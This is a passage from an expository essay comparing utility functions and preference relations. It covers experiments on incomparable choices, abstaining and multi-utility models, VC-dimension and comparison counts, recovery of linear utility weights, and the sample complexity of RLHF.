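People answered "don't know" mainly when the hidden payoffs mattered to the comparison, not whenever payoffs were hidden. In the main experiment, they tended to rank similar gambles the same and to say "don't know" about gambles that were further apart. We would expect this if "don't know" reflects difficult trade-offs rather than small differences.

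More information would probably not have helped much, since 37% of people still used "don't know" at least once when Nielsen and Rigotti told them the exact probability. The main difficulty seems to be people's tastes, such as how much risk they will accept, rather than their beliefs. Vague beliefs can still make some choices hard. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should prefer the $14 gamble if the chance of a verb is below 5/14, or about 0.36, so they may be unable to choose if they can say only that the chance is between 0.3 and 0.4.

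When the same people compared the gambles without the two extra answers, violations of transitivity rose from 1.7% to 4.0% of choices, or from 3.3% if we count violations that involve ties. People also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal incomparability that people are unaware of, which would mean that 98% of participants have incomplete preferences. The 98% figure is weak evidence, because if everyone had complete preferences and made random errors at a rate of 14%, almost everyone would still reverse at least one of about 50 answers. Reversals were also most common for the pairs that other people marked "don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80. This is better evidence of incomparability, although people might also reverse their answers or mark "don't know" because two gambles have nearly equal utility.

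Other studies try to rule out further explanations. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), people can select every option in a set and receive one at random, so they lose nothing by reporting indifference. In *Difficult Decisions* (2025), Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill work out which choices broad classes of complete preferences could produce, and count only choices outside that range as incomparability. They find that flexible models of complete preferences often cannot explain choices that violate standard expected utility, but that indifference and hedging also lead people to randomize.

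The evidence that some people have incomplete preferences is good, but the share of affected comparisons depends heavily on the options. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choice approximates people's tastes fairly well for simple gambles. When they made some gambles complicated, the share of people who answered "don't know" at least once rose to 76%.

### Abstaining from uncertain predictions

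A program that learns only from forced choices can still leave pairs unranked when its predictions are uncertain. Weiwei Cheng, Michaël Rademaker, Bernard De Baets and Eyke Hüllermeier proposed a way to do this in 2010. The program keeps only the predictions of a relation model that reach some threshold, then adds every preference that follows from them by transitivity. If the result contains a cycle, the program raises the threshold until there are no cycles, which leaves a partial order.

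In the cycle from the previous section, A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.65, and C beats A with probability 0.6.

| Threshold | Predictions kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | All three | Cycle, so the threshold must rise |
| 0.65 | A over B, B over C | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| 0.9 | A over B | A ≻ B, with C unranked |

A drawback appears in the middle row, where the program ranks A above C by transitivity, although the relation model gave that preference a probability of only 0.4.

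A higher threshold usually makes the remaining predictions more accurate but leaves more pairs unranked. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy as the number of correctly ranked pairs minus the number of wrongly ranked ones, divided by the number ranked. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to its rankings of 60 pairs and 60% to its rankings of another 40, and these probabilities are right. If it ranks all 100, we expect 81 correct and 19 wrong, a score of 0.62. If it ranks only the first 60, we expect 57 correct and 3 wrong, and the score rises to 0.90 while coverage falls to 60%.

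A utility model can also abstain, by ranking two flats only if their utilities differ by more than some δ. The resulting ranking never contains a cycle, but it can't reproduce every partial order. In the example with size and location, the tenant prefers C to A and D to B and cannot compare the other pairs. If the model reproduces these two preferences, u(C) − u(A) and u(D) − u(B) both exceed δ. Their sum exceeds 2δ and equals (u(C) − u(B)) + (u(D) − u(A)), so at least one of these last two differences also exceeds δ. The model would therefore rank C above B or D above A.

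With either kind of model, the program leaves a pair unranked when its prediction is uncertain, even if the tenant has a clear preference. Conversely, if she always settles hard cases by commute, the program will rank flats with high confidence even though she can't compare them. The remedy is to collect different data, for example by adding "I can't compare them" to the form and training a classifier to predict that answer along with the others.

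### Several utilities at once

We can also represent incomparability directly by giving the tenant several utility functions and ranking x at least as high as y only if every function does. The example with size and location uses this rule. Unlike a one-way utility, a set of utility functions reproduces both the ranked and the unranked pairs.

On a finite set, every transitive preference relation in which each option is at least as good as itself has a representation of this kind. For each option z, let u_z(x) be 1 if x ≽ z and 0 otherwise. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x ≽ z whenever y ≽ z, so u_z(x) ≥ u_z(y) for every z. Conversely, if u_z(x) ≥ u_z(y) for every z, then u_y(x) ≥ u_y(y) = 1, so x ≽ y.

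Efe Ok proved in 2002 that some incomplete preferences on infinite sets can be represented by a finite list of continuous utility functions, if the preferences are not too incomplete. The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok mentioned earlier covers preferences over lotteries.

The proof above uses one utility per option, but far fewer are often enough. Two are enough for any partial order on up to five options, and half the number of options is always enough for larger sets. The learned utilities may therefore differ from the tenant's actual criteria. If she judges A, B and C by rent, size and commute and can't compare any two of them, two utilities reproduce her preferences, one ranking them A, B, C and the other C, B, A.

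Any such set produces a transitive relation, so it cannot represent cycles. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds both incomparability and cycles in its experimental data, and points out that the standard models of choice under uncertainty drop only completeness or only transitivity. Models that drop both exist in principle, but nobody had yet given them the form of those standard models or tested them on data.

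### Learning from sets of acceptable options

To learn several utilities, a program needs answers in which people can keep more than one option. A *choice function* takes a set of options and returns those the person would keep. When the tenant sees all four flats, she keeps C and D and rejects A and B. She doesn't have to say which flat made her reject A.

If she keeps two flats, she may find them equally good or be unable to compare them. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga assume she cannot compare them, and rule out ties. In their model, she rejects a flat if some flat she keeps is better on every utility, and keeps two flats only if neither is better than the other on every utility. They allow for mistakes by replacing each "better" with a probability. If x exceeds y by d on one utility, x counts as better on that utility with probability Φ(d/σ).

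Take σ = 1. C trails D by 2 on size and leads by 3 on location, so the probability that neither beats the other on both is

1 − Φ(−2)·Φ(3) − Φ(2)·Φ(−3) ≈ 0.98.

The probability that at least one of C and D beats A on both utilities is about 0.85, and it is the same for B. The model therefore gives her whole answer a probability of about 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.71. With only one utility, the probability that neither C nor D beats the other would be 1 − Φ(d) − Φ(−d), which is zero for every d, so she could not keep both flats, however noisy her choices were.

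The program starts with a Gaussian process for each utility, as in Chu and Ghahramani's method, and searches for utilities that make the recorded choices probable. It selects the number of utilities by estimating how well a model with each number would predict choices left out of training. In a simulated example by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, the method recovered two hidden utility curves from 100 choices among 60 options, up to changes of scale that don't affect any choice.

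Ties remain a problem. If two flats have identical scores on two utilities, the model gives a probability of only ½ that the tenant keeps both. When she does keep both, the model can therefore fit her answer better with utilities that show a false trade-off between the flats. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon also describe a person with one utility who keeps both options whenever the difference is too small to notice. To distinguish these cases, we again need small improvements or separate answers for "equally good" and "can't compare".

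Which flats the tenant keeps also depends on the rule she uses. Suppose a flat E scores 6 on both size and location. Neither C nor D is better on both, so she keeps E under the rule above. But if she keeps only flats that are best on at least one utility, she rejects E, because D scores highest on size and C on location. A weighted sum would never select E either, because E scores 6 whatever the weights, and the better of C and D always scores at least 6.2.

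### Choosing without a complete order

A common objection is that none of this matters in practice, because the tenant has to rent one flat. If she signs the lease for C, she has apparently ranked it above D.

In his reply, Amartya Sen distinguishes *optimal* options from *maximal* ones. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is strictly better. The two coincide when preferences are complete. In the original example, C and D are both maximal, but neither is optimal because the renter cannot compare them. She can rent either one without claiming that it is at least as good as the other.

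Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015) note in *Higher-Order Decision Theory* that a partial order always leaves a maximal option to choose. On a finite set, we can start with any flat and keep moving to a better one. Because there are no cycles, we never return to an earlier flat, so we eventually reach a flat that no other beats.

Someone who insists on an optimal option may end up with nothing. Costa-Gomes and colleagues repeat a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one. In their model, people likewise defer unless one option is at least as good as all the others. For 81% of the people who deferred, this model fitted better than ordinary utility maximization, but that was an easy test because a utility maximizer would never pay to defer.

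Choosing a maximal option rules out fewer options as the number of criteria grows. If 100 flats have independent random scores, about 5 will be maximal on average with two criteria, 14 with three and 28 with four. A program can show the tenant this shortlist or apply a second rule, such as choosing the flat with the shortest commute. If the second rule is a fixed utility function that respects her preferences, the program's choices will look like those of a utility maximizer. The program can still record which choices her preferences support and which came from the second rule.

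The tenant may also come to rank more pairs over time. *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set* (Abul Naga and Papi, 2019) models this as a series of partial orders, each of which keeps all earlier preferences and adds new ones until every pair is ranked. She might rent C this year and, after twelve months in a small flat, decide that she prefers D. A program trained on forced choices would treat one of those decisions as a mistake, even though she had never ranked C above D.

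## Which of the two is harder to learn

The usual argument that utility functions are harder to learn starts from the fact that, unlike preference relations, they have to rank every pair of flats without cycles. But "harder" might mean that a utility function gives us more once we have it, that it takes more comparisons to find, that its numbers are difficult to recover, or that training and prediction take more computation.

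### Turning one into the other

In computer science, one problem is at least as hard as another if a solution to the first always provides a solution to the second. By this standard, the utility function is harder. If we know that flats A, B and C have utilities 3, 2 and 1, we can predict any comparison by checking which number is higher. If we know only a relation, and it puts A over B, B over C and C over A, no utility function reproduces it. In a 2010 tutorial, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier write that a utility function induces a ranking, "but not the other way around". (Every ranking of a finite set does have utility functions, but it has many and doesn't single one out.)

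A utility function still doesn't necessarily take more data to learn. If the tenant has a ranking of the flats, a perfectly learned relation is that ranking, and we can compute a utility function from it without asking more questions. Each flat's utility is the number of flats it is at least as good as.

The conversion still works approximately when the learned relation contains errors. Suppose the relation is wrong on 5% of pairs. The tenant's true ranking contradicts it on those 5%, so the ranking closest to the relation contradicts it on at most 5%. Wherever the two rankings differ, one of them must contradict the relation, so they differ on at most 10% of pairs. Finding the closest ranking is NP-hard, but Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier mention a randomised version of quicksort that contradicts, on average, at most three times as many predictions as necessary. Its ranking therefore contradicts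 the relation on at most 15% of pairs on average, and is wrong on at most 20%.

If a tenant has a utility function, predicting her choices never takes more data than learning her utilities, because we could learn the utilities and predict from them. But a relation model can take more data to learn than a utility model, because it also has to allow for tenants with cyclic preferences.

### How many comparisons each one needs

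Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a class of models by its *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension. Here, each model predicts the winner of every pair. A class *shatters* a set of pairs if, for every way of assigning winners to those pairs, some model in the class predicts all the assigned winners. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Knowing the winners of some pairs in a shattered set doesn't rule out any winners for the others.

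Rankings of three flats shatter the two pairs A–B and B–C, because each of the four possible combinations of results fits some ranking. They don't shatter all three pairs, because two of the eight possible combinations are cycles, so their VC dimension is 2.

For n options, the VC dimension of rankings is n − 1. To see why, draw a line between the two options in each pair:

- The n − 1 pairs of neighbours in a chain form no loop. Whichever winners we assign, they can't form a cycle, so some ranking agrees with all of them.
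- Any n pairs among n options contain a loop. We can assign the winners so that they form a cycle around it, and no ranking agrees with that.

*An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Ailon, 2010) uses the second half of this argument to bound the dimension, and *Semantic Sort* (2013) gives both halves. If either item in a pair can win, whatever the results of the other pairs, the class shatters all n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

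| Options | VC dimension of rankings | VC dimension of arbitrary relations | Fewest noise-free comparisons that always suffice to sort, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 45 | 22 |
| 100 | 99 | 4,950 | 525 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 499,500 | 8,530 |

The last column applies when we choose the questions and want the exact ranking. There are 100! ≈ 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ rankings of 100 flats, or about 2^524.8. In the worst case, each answer rules out at most half of the remaining rankings, so we need at least 525 answers. We can find the ranking with at most 573 by adding the flats one at a time to a sorted list, comparing each new flat with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. For an arbitrary relation, we need all 4,950 comparisons, because no answer implies any other.

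The 99 comparisons between neighbours in the final ranking would be enough to establish it. We need more than 500 because we don't know beforehand which flats will be neighbours.

Often we can't choose the pairs and want only an approximate ranking. Suppose each comparison is a random pair of the 100 flats, and the tenant answers without error. A ranking that is wrong on more than 10% of pairs has a probability below 0.9 of agreeing with one answer, and below 0.9³⁴⁸¹ of agreeing with 3,481 answers. There are 100! possible rankings, so the probability that any ranking this inaccurate agrees with all the answers is below 100! × 0.9³⁴⁸¹, which is less than 0.05. So with at least 95% probability, every ranking that fits all 3,481 answers is right on at least 90% of pairs.

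The same answers are much less useful if we don't assume that she has a ranking. Some pairs come up more than once, so the answers cover only about half of all pairs, and if we guess the rest, we get about 25% of all pairs wrong. For 1,000 flats, the same argument requires 56,142 random comparisons to learn a ranking. Those comparisons cover only 11% of the pairs, so for an arbitrary relation we would still get about 45% of all pairs wrong.

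Ailon considers the harder case in which the answers may contain cycles and we want the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. If we compare random pairs of n options, a number of comparisons proportional to n log n is enough to find a ranking that contradicts more answers than the best one by at most a fixed percentage of all pairs. This ranking can still put some options many places from where they belong. If we want every option within a few places of its position in the best ranking, the guarantee requires at least as many comparisons as there are pairs.

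In Ailon's own method, each question depends on earlier answers. The method splits the options into ordered blocks using only about n times a power of log n comparisons. Some ranking that respects these blocks contradicts at most 1 + ε times as many answers as the best ranking does. The order between blocks needs no further questions, and a random sample is accurate enough within each large block because even the best ranking contradicts many answers there. Finding a good ranking therefore takes far fewer answers than learning the whole relation, even if the relation has cycles. The ranking can still be hard to compute, and it doesn't preserve the cycles.

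### What features change

The counts above assume that we identify each option only by name. If we also describe each flat by its features, we can learn about one flat from comparisons of others, and the number of feature weights matters more than the number of flats.

A utility that is a weighted sum of m features has m weights. Fitting it means finding a separating plane through the origin, and *On the Learnability of Multilabel Ranking* (2023) gives the VC dimension of such planes as m. (*Active Learning Using Smooth Relative Regret Approximations with Applications* (2011) gives an upper bound of m − 1. That can't be right for m = 1, because a positive and a negative weight order the same pair differently, so the dimension is at least 1.)

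To allow cycles, a relation model can multiply features of one flat by features of the other. If x and y are the feature lists of the two flats, each pair of features i and j contributes a term x_i·y_j − x_j·y_i with its own weight, so m features need m(m − 1)/2 weights. That is 45 weights for 10 features and 4,950 for 100. With only rent, size and commute, the relation model has three weights, the same number as the utility model. But to represent an ordinary weighted sum as well, the relation model needs an extra feature that equals 1 for every flat. This raises the count to m(m + 1)/2, or 6 weights for the three original features.

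Utility functions also differ greatly from one another. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* (Bigot, Fargier and colleagues, 2012) studies utilities that are sums of terms, each depending on at most k features. In one example, a diner prefers beef to fish with red wine and mustard, but fish to beef with white wine and lemon. No sum of separate utilities for the dish, the wine and the condiment can represent this, but a sum that includes terms depending on two features can.

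Suppose the options have 10 yes-or-no features, so there are 1,024 of them. The table shows how much each assumption reduces the VC dimension.

| Assumption | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Every pair has a winner | 523,776 |
| Some ranking exists | 1,023 |
| Utility is a sum of terms with at most two features each | At most 201 |
| Utility is a weighted sum of the features | 10 |

The 201 comes from a bound that Bigot and colleagues prove, which counts the possible entries in all the terms. They also show that, for any fixed k, a program can learn such a utility efficiently from noise-free comparisons by turning each comparison into a linear inequality and solving all the inequalities together.

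Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier give an even more restrictive example. Four yes-or-no features produce 16 options and about 2 × 10¹³ possible rankings. Only 384 of these rankings are lexicographic, where one feature decides first, another breaks ties, and so on. Identifying one of the 384 takes at least 9 comparisons, while identifying an arbitrary ranking takes at least 45 and an arbitrary relation takes all 120 possible comparisons. They add that the lexicographic assumption is very strong and will rarely be justified in practice.

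The restricted object is therefore easier to learn, provided the restriction holds. But a utility model isn't always more restrictive than a relation model. A neural network that scores single flats can be far more flexible than a relation model with 55 weights, and may need more data.

### When a relation model overtakes a utility model

Real answers are noisy, so we also have to estimate probabilities. When a model is correct and we have enough data, estimating k independent numbers from N comparisons adds about k/(2N) nats of log loss per comparison. For 100 flats, a Bradley-Terry model requires estimating 99 utility gaps, while a separate tally for each pair requires estimating 4,950 probabilities. If the tenant's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the tally needs 50 times as many comparisons to predict equally well.

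If the choices are cyclic, the utility model has a loss that more data can't remove. Suppose 101 flats form a circle, and each beats the next 50 with probability 2/3. The best utilities are all equal, which costs 0.057 nats per comparison, as in the three-flat cycle. The tally has no such cost, but it has to estimate 5,050 probabilities. Its expected loss falls below the utility model's only after about 44,000 comparisons, or roughly nine for each pair. If each flat beats the next 50 with probability 0.55 instead, the tally needs about 494,000 comparisons, or 98 for each pair. (These are rough figures, and the tally needs smoothing so that it never gives a probability of 0 or 1.)

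Which of the two is harder to learn depends on what we measure. If we only count correctly predicted winners, the tally outperforms the utility model much sooner. After one comparison of each pair in the 2/3 circle, the tally predicts the likelier winner two thirds of the time, while the utility model does no better than guessing.

Most relation models share information between pairs, so they need less data than a tally. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark tests, the general preference model did about as well as the Bradley-Terry model or slightly better, so its extra flexibility did little harm. Because those tests contained no cycles, they don't show how much the flexibility would help with cyclic preferences.

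### Recovering the weights

Predicting the tenant's choices only requires ranking the options correctly. Recovering how much the tenant cares about each feature is a more demanding goal. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study the two goals separately. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of m features, each between 0 and 1, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. They call learning efficient if the number of comparisons grows at most polynomially in m and in the inverses of the allowed error and the allowed probability of failure.

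| How the program gets its pairs | Predicting the better option | Recovering the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, no noise | Efficient | Impossible for some distributions of pairs |
| Random pairs, noisy answers | Not efficient for every distribution, but efficient under extra conditions | Efficient under Bradley-Terry noise if the pairs vary enough |
| Program chooses pairs, no noise | Efficient | Efficient |
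| Program chooses pairs, noisy answers | Efficient under extra conditions | Efficient under Bradley-Terry noise |

The first entry follows from the separating plane described earlier. Without noise, a constant multiple of (m + log(1/δ))/ε comparisons is enough, with probability 1 − δ, to predict all but a fraction ε of new pairs correctly.

Random pairs may still be useless for recovering the weights. Suppose the tenant only sees pairs in which one flat is cheaper, larger and closer than the other. She always picks that flat, whatever her weights are. A tenant who cares only about rent gives the same answers as one who cares only about size, so no program can tell them apart.

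Prediction looks easy here because the test pairs are the same kind as the training pairs. A relation model trained on these comparisons would also predict them perfectly but have no basis for predicting a choice between a cheap flat and a large one. The impossibility result therefore doesn't give relation models an advantage on new kinds of pairs.

The gap between predicting choices and recovering the weights also depends on a badly chosen set of pairs. If the differences between the two flats' features point in every direction equally often, two sets of weights that are θ degrees apart disagree on a fraction θ/180 of the pairs. A program that predicts 99% of noise-free choices correctly then also recovers the weights to within 1.8 degrees of the true ones.

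#### What noise changes

Noise makes prediction harder when the options are nearly tied. If the tenant picks the better flat only 51% of the time, we have to ask about 6,800 times for the majority answer to be right with 95% probability. Ge and colleagues prove their negative result with a distribution that contains only such close pairs. As the allowed error ε shrinks, the options get closer so quickly that the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially in 1/ε.

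A relation model would face the same problem, since it would also have to learn which of two nearly equal flats is better from answers that are almost random. The result also counts an error on a near-tie as a full error, though renting the slightly worse flat would hardly matter to the tenant. Ge and colleagues show that prediction is efficient again under conditions that make near-ties rare enough, and these conditions allow both Bradley-Terry and normally distributed noise.

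Noise of a known form helps recover the weights. In the earlier example, the tenant only sees pairs in which one flat is better on every feature. Under a Bradley-Terry model, she sometimes picks the worse flat, and how often depends on the difference in utility. If she picks a flat with a large rent advantage 70% of the time and a flat with an equally large size advantage 55% of the time, she cares more about rent.

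Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao had already proved that maximum likelihood recovers the weights under Bradley-Terry noise. Ge and colleagues extend the result to other known forms of noise. With n comparisons, the distance between the estimated and true weights shrinks in proportion to √(m/n), as long as the pairs vary in every direction. If every pair differed in rent and size by the same amounts, we could learn only one combination of the two weights.

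#### Choosing the questions

A program that chooses its own pairs can find the weights by repeated halving. Suppose a tenant gives weight w to low rent and 1 − w to size. We offer her two flats, one ahead by a on rent and the other ahead by b on size. She picks the cheaper one if w·a > (1 − w)·b, that is, if w > b/(a + b). If a = b, her choice shows whether w is above ½, and the next pair can test ¼ or ¾. Ten answers narrow w to an interval of length 1/1,024. If b/(a + b) were random and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the same precision would take about 2,000 answers.

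Ge and colleagues apply the same idea to each dimension in turn. Without noise, the number of questions grows in proportion to m·log(√m/ε), where ε is the allowed distance from the true weights. The program must construct options with the features it needs. This is easy for fictional flats, but writing a response whose embedding has exactly the required values is much harder.

When answers are noisy, the program repeats each question and takes the majority answer. If the answers split too evenly, it stops, because the true weights must then lie near the boundary it is testing. Under Bradley-Terry noise, the number of comparisons is still polynomial.

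They also conclude that, under Bradley-Terry noise, choosing the questions takes far fewer comparisons than using random pairs, but their formula doesn't support this. The number of repetitions is proportional to 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ = σ(ε/√(m − 1)) is the probability of a correct answer at the required precision. For small ε, this is about 16(m − 1)/ε², or about 3,200 with three features and ε = 0.1, before any constant factors. The bound for random pairs also grows as 1/ε², so these results don't establish that choosing the questions is better when answers are noisy.

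### Training and prediction

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier consider relation models simpler to train, because a program can use each comparison directly instead of treating it as a constraint on an unobserved utility function. They consider prediction harder with relation models, because a learned relation may contain cycles, in which case it doesn't define a unique ranking. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Advances in Machine Learning for the Behavioral Sciences*, write that utility functions are often easier to apply because they enforce transitivity.

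Part of the difference in training is only in how the two methods are described. An ordinary classifier can also fit a linear utility function, so the constraint is no harder to use than the comparison.

Computing time can still differ. Suppose we have 1,000 training examples, each with one correct label out of 10, and training time grows with the square of the number of examples. Each example gives nine preferences, one for the correct label over each of the others.

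| Method | Training sets | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier per pair of labels | 45 sets of about 200 | 1.8 million |
| One classifier per label against the rest | 10 sets of 1,000 | 10 million |
| All utilities together (constraint classification) | 1 set of 9,000 | 81 million |

The pairwise method is fastest here because many small problems take less time than one large one. This advantage disappears if training time grows only in proportion to the number of examples, because the first and last methods each process 9,000 examples. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's tutorial mentions an algorithm from 2006 that trains a linear ranking model in linear time.

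Prediction, however, is more demanding with the pairwise method, which has to store 45 classifiers and run up to 45 of them, while a utility model computes only 10 scores.

If we only need the top label, we can usually skip some of these runs. The tutorial describes a method called *quick weighted voting*, which keeps a running total of each label's losses. At each step, it compares the label with the smallest total to the next lowest one it hasn't been paired with. The method can stop once the label with the smallest total has been paired with all the others, because their totals can only rise. A fixed sequence of knock-out comparisons is faster, needing only nine for 10 labels, but it is considerably less accurate.

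One practical advantage of a relation model at this stage is that we can use the same predictions, without retraining, to find the ranking with either the best expected Spearman correlation or the best expected Kendall's tau.

Hüllermeier and colleagues say relations are easier to learn because people find it difficult to give consistent scores. This difficulty is a good reason to ask for comparisons instead of scores, but not to prefer a relation model, since a utility model can learn from the same comparisons.

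### Learning to act

Both kinds of model can also guide a program that takes a series of actions. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) ask how much harder reinforcement learning becomes when people compare the program's behaviour instead of giving it numerical rewards. They separately count how many times the program has to try something in its environment and how many comparisons people have to make.

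If people's preferences come from a utility function with a known form of noise, we can use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and a converter that turns people's comparisons into rewards. The converter keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for a new sequence of actions, the converter checks whether all these functions roughly agree on it. If they do, it returns that reward without asking anyone. Otherwise, it asks people to compare the new sequence with a fixed reference sequence many times and calculates a reward from the win rate. For example, under a Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 73% means the new sequence's reward is about 1 higher than the reference's.

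Wang and colleagues prove that the program then needs no more trials in its environment than it would with numerical rewards. The number of human comparisons depends on how complex the reward function is and how accurate the rewards must be, but not on the number of trials.

The number of comparisons needed can still be enormous. It is proportional to 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into win probabilities. If people compare single actions whose rewards differ by at most 1, a Bradley-Terry curve has a slope of at least 0.197, and 1/α² is about 26. If they compare whole sequences whose rewards can differ by 10, the slope can be as low as 0.000045, and 1/α² is then nearly 500 million. The number is so large because sequences with rewards 9 and 10 higher than the reference's both win almost every time, so comparisons with the reference barely distinguish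 them.

Asking people to rank several sequences at once could reduce the number of questions. Under the Luce model, a ranking of K sequences provides K/2 independent comparisons. Wang and colleagues doubt that this works with real people, because someone ranking several copies of the same two items would have to judge each pair of copies independently.

#### Why the order is not enough

Wang and colleagues also prove that the best way to act can be impossible to identify if people never make mistakes, or if we don't know how their mistakes depend on the difference in utility. This is the same problem as measuring cardinal utility. Suppose one action always gets the tenant flat B, and another gets her A or C with equal chances. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, the first action is better only when B's utility is above ½, and we can't determine that from her ranking A ≻ B ≻ C.

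A utility function is harder to learn from error-free comparisons than a preference relation is. Three comparisons are enough to determine the whole relation over A, B and C, but no number of comparisons determines the utility of B.

#### Acting without a utility function

If people's preferences are cyclic, there may be no best way to act, so Wang and colleagues look for the same kind of equilibrium mixture as in Nash learning. They show how to find one by training two players against each other in separate copies of the environment.

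When people judge only the final outcomes, each player can use an existing algorithm for environments whose rewards keep changing. After each round, a person compares the two players' outcomes, and the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0. If the algorithm's total reward after K rounds falls short of the best fixed strategy's by β√K, 16β²/ε² rounds are enough to come within ε of the desired mixture.

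This method needs a person to make a comparison in every round, whereas the converter for utility-based preferences needs one only when its reward functions disagree. Here, assuming a utility function saves human effort, as it did when we ranked 100 flats. When preferences depend on the whole sequence of actions, Wang and colleagues need a more complex algorithm and further conditions on the environment and the preferences.

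The mixture also differs from maximizing expected utility when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one action always results in B for the tenant, and another results in A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. She prefers the second action's outcome 60% of the time, so the method always chooses the second action, even if C is uninhabitable. With utilities of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, the first action has an expected utility of 0.9 and the second only 0.6.
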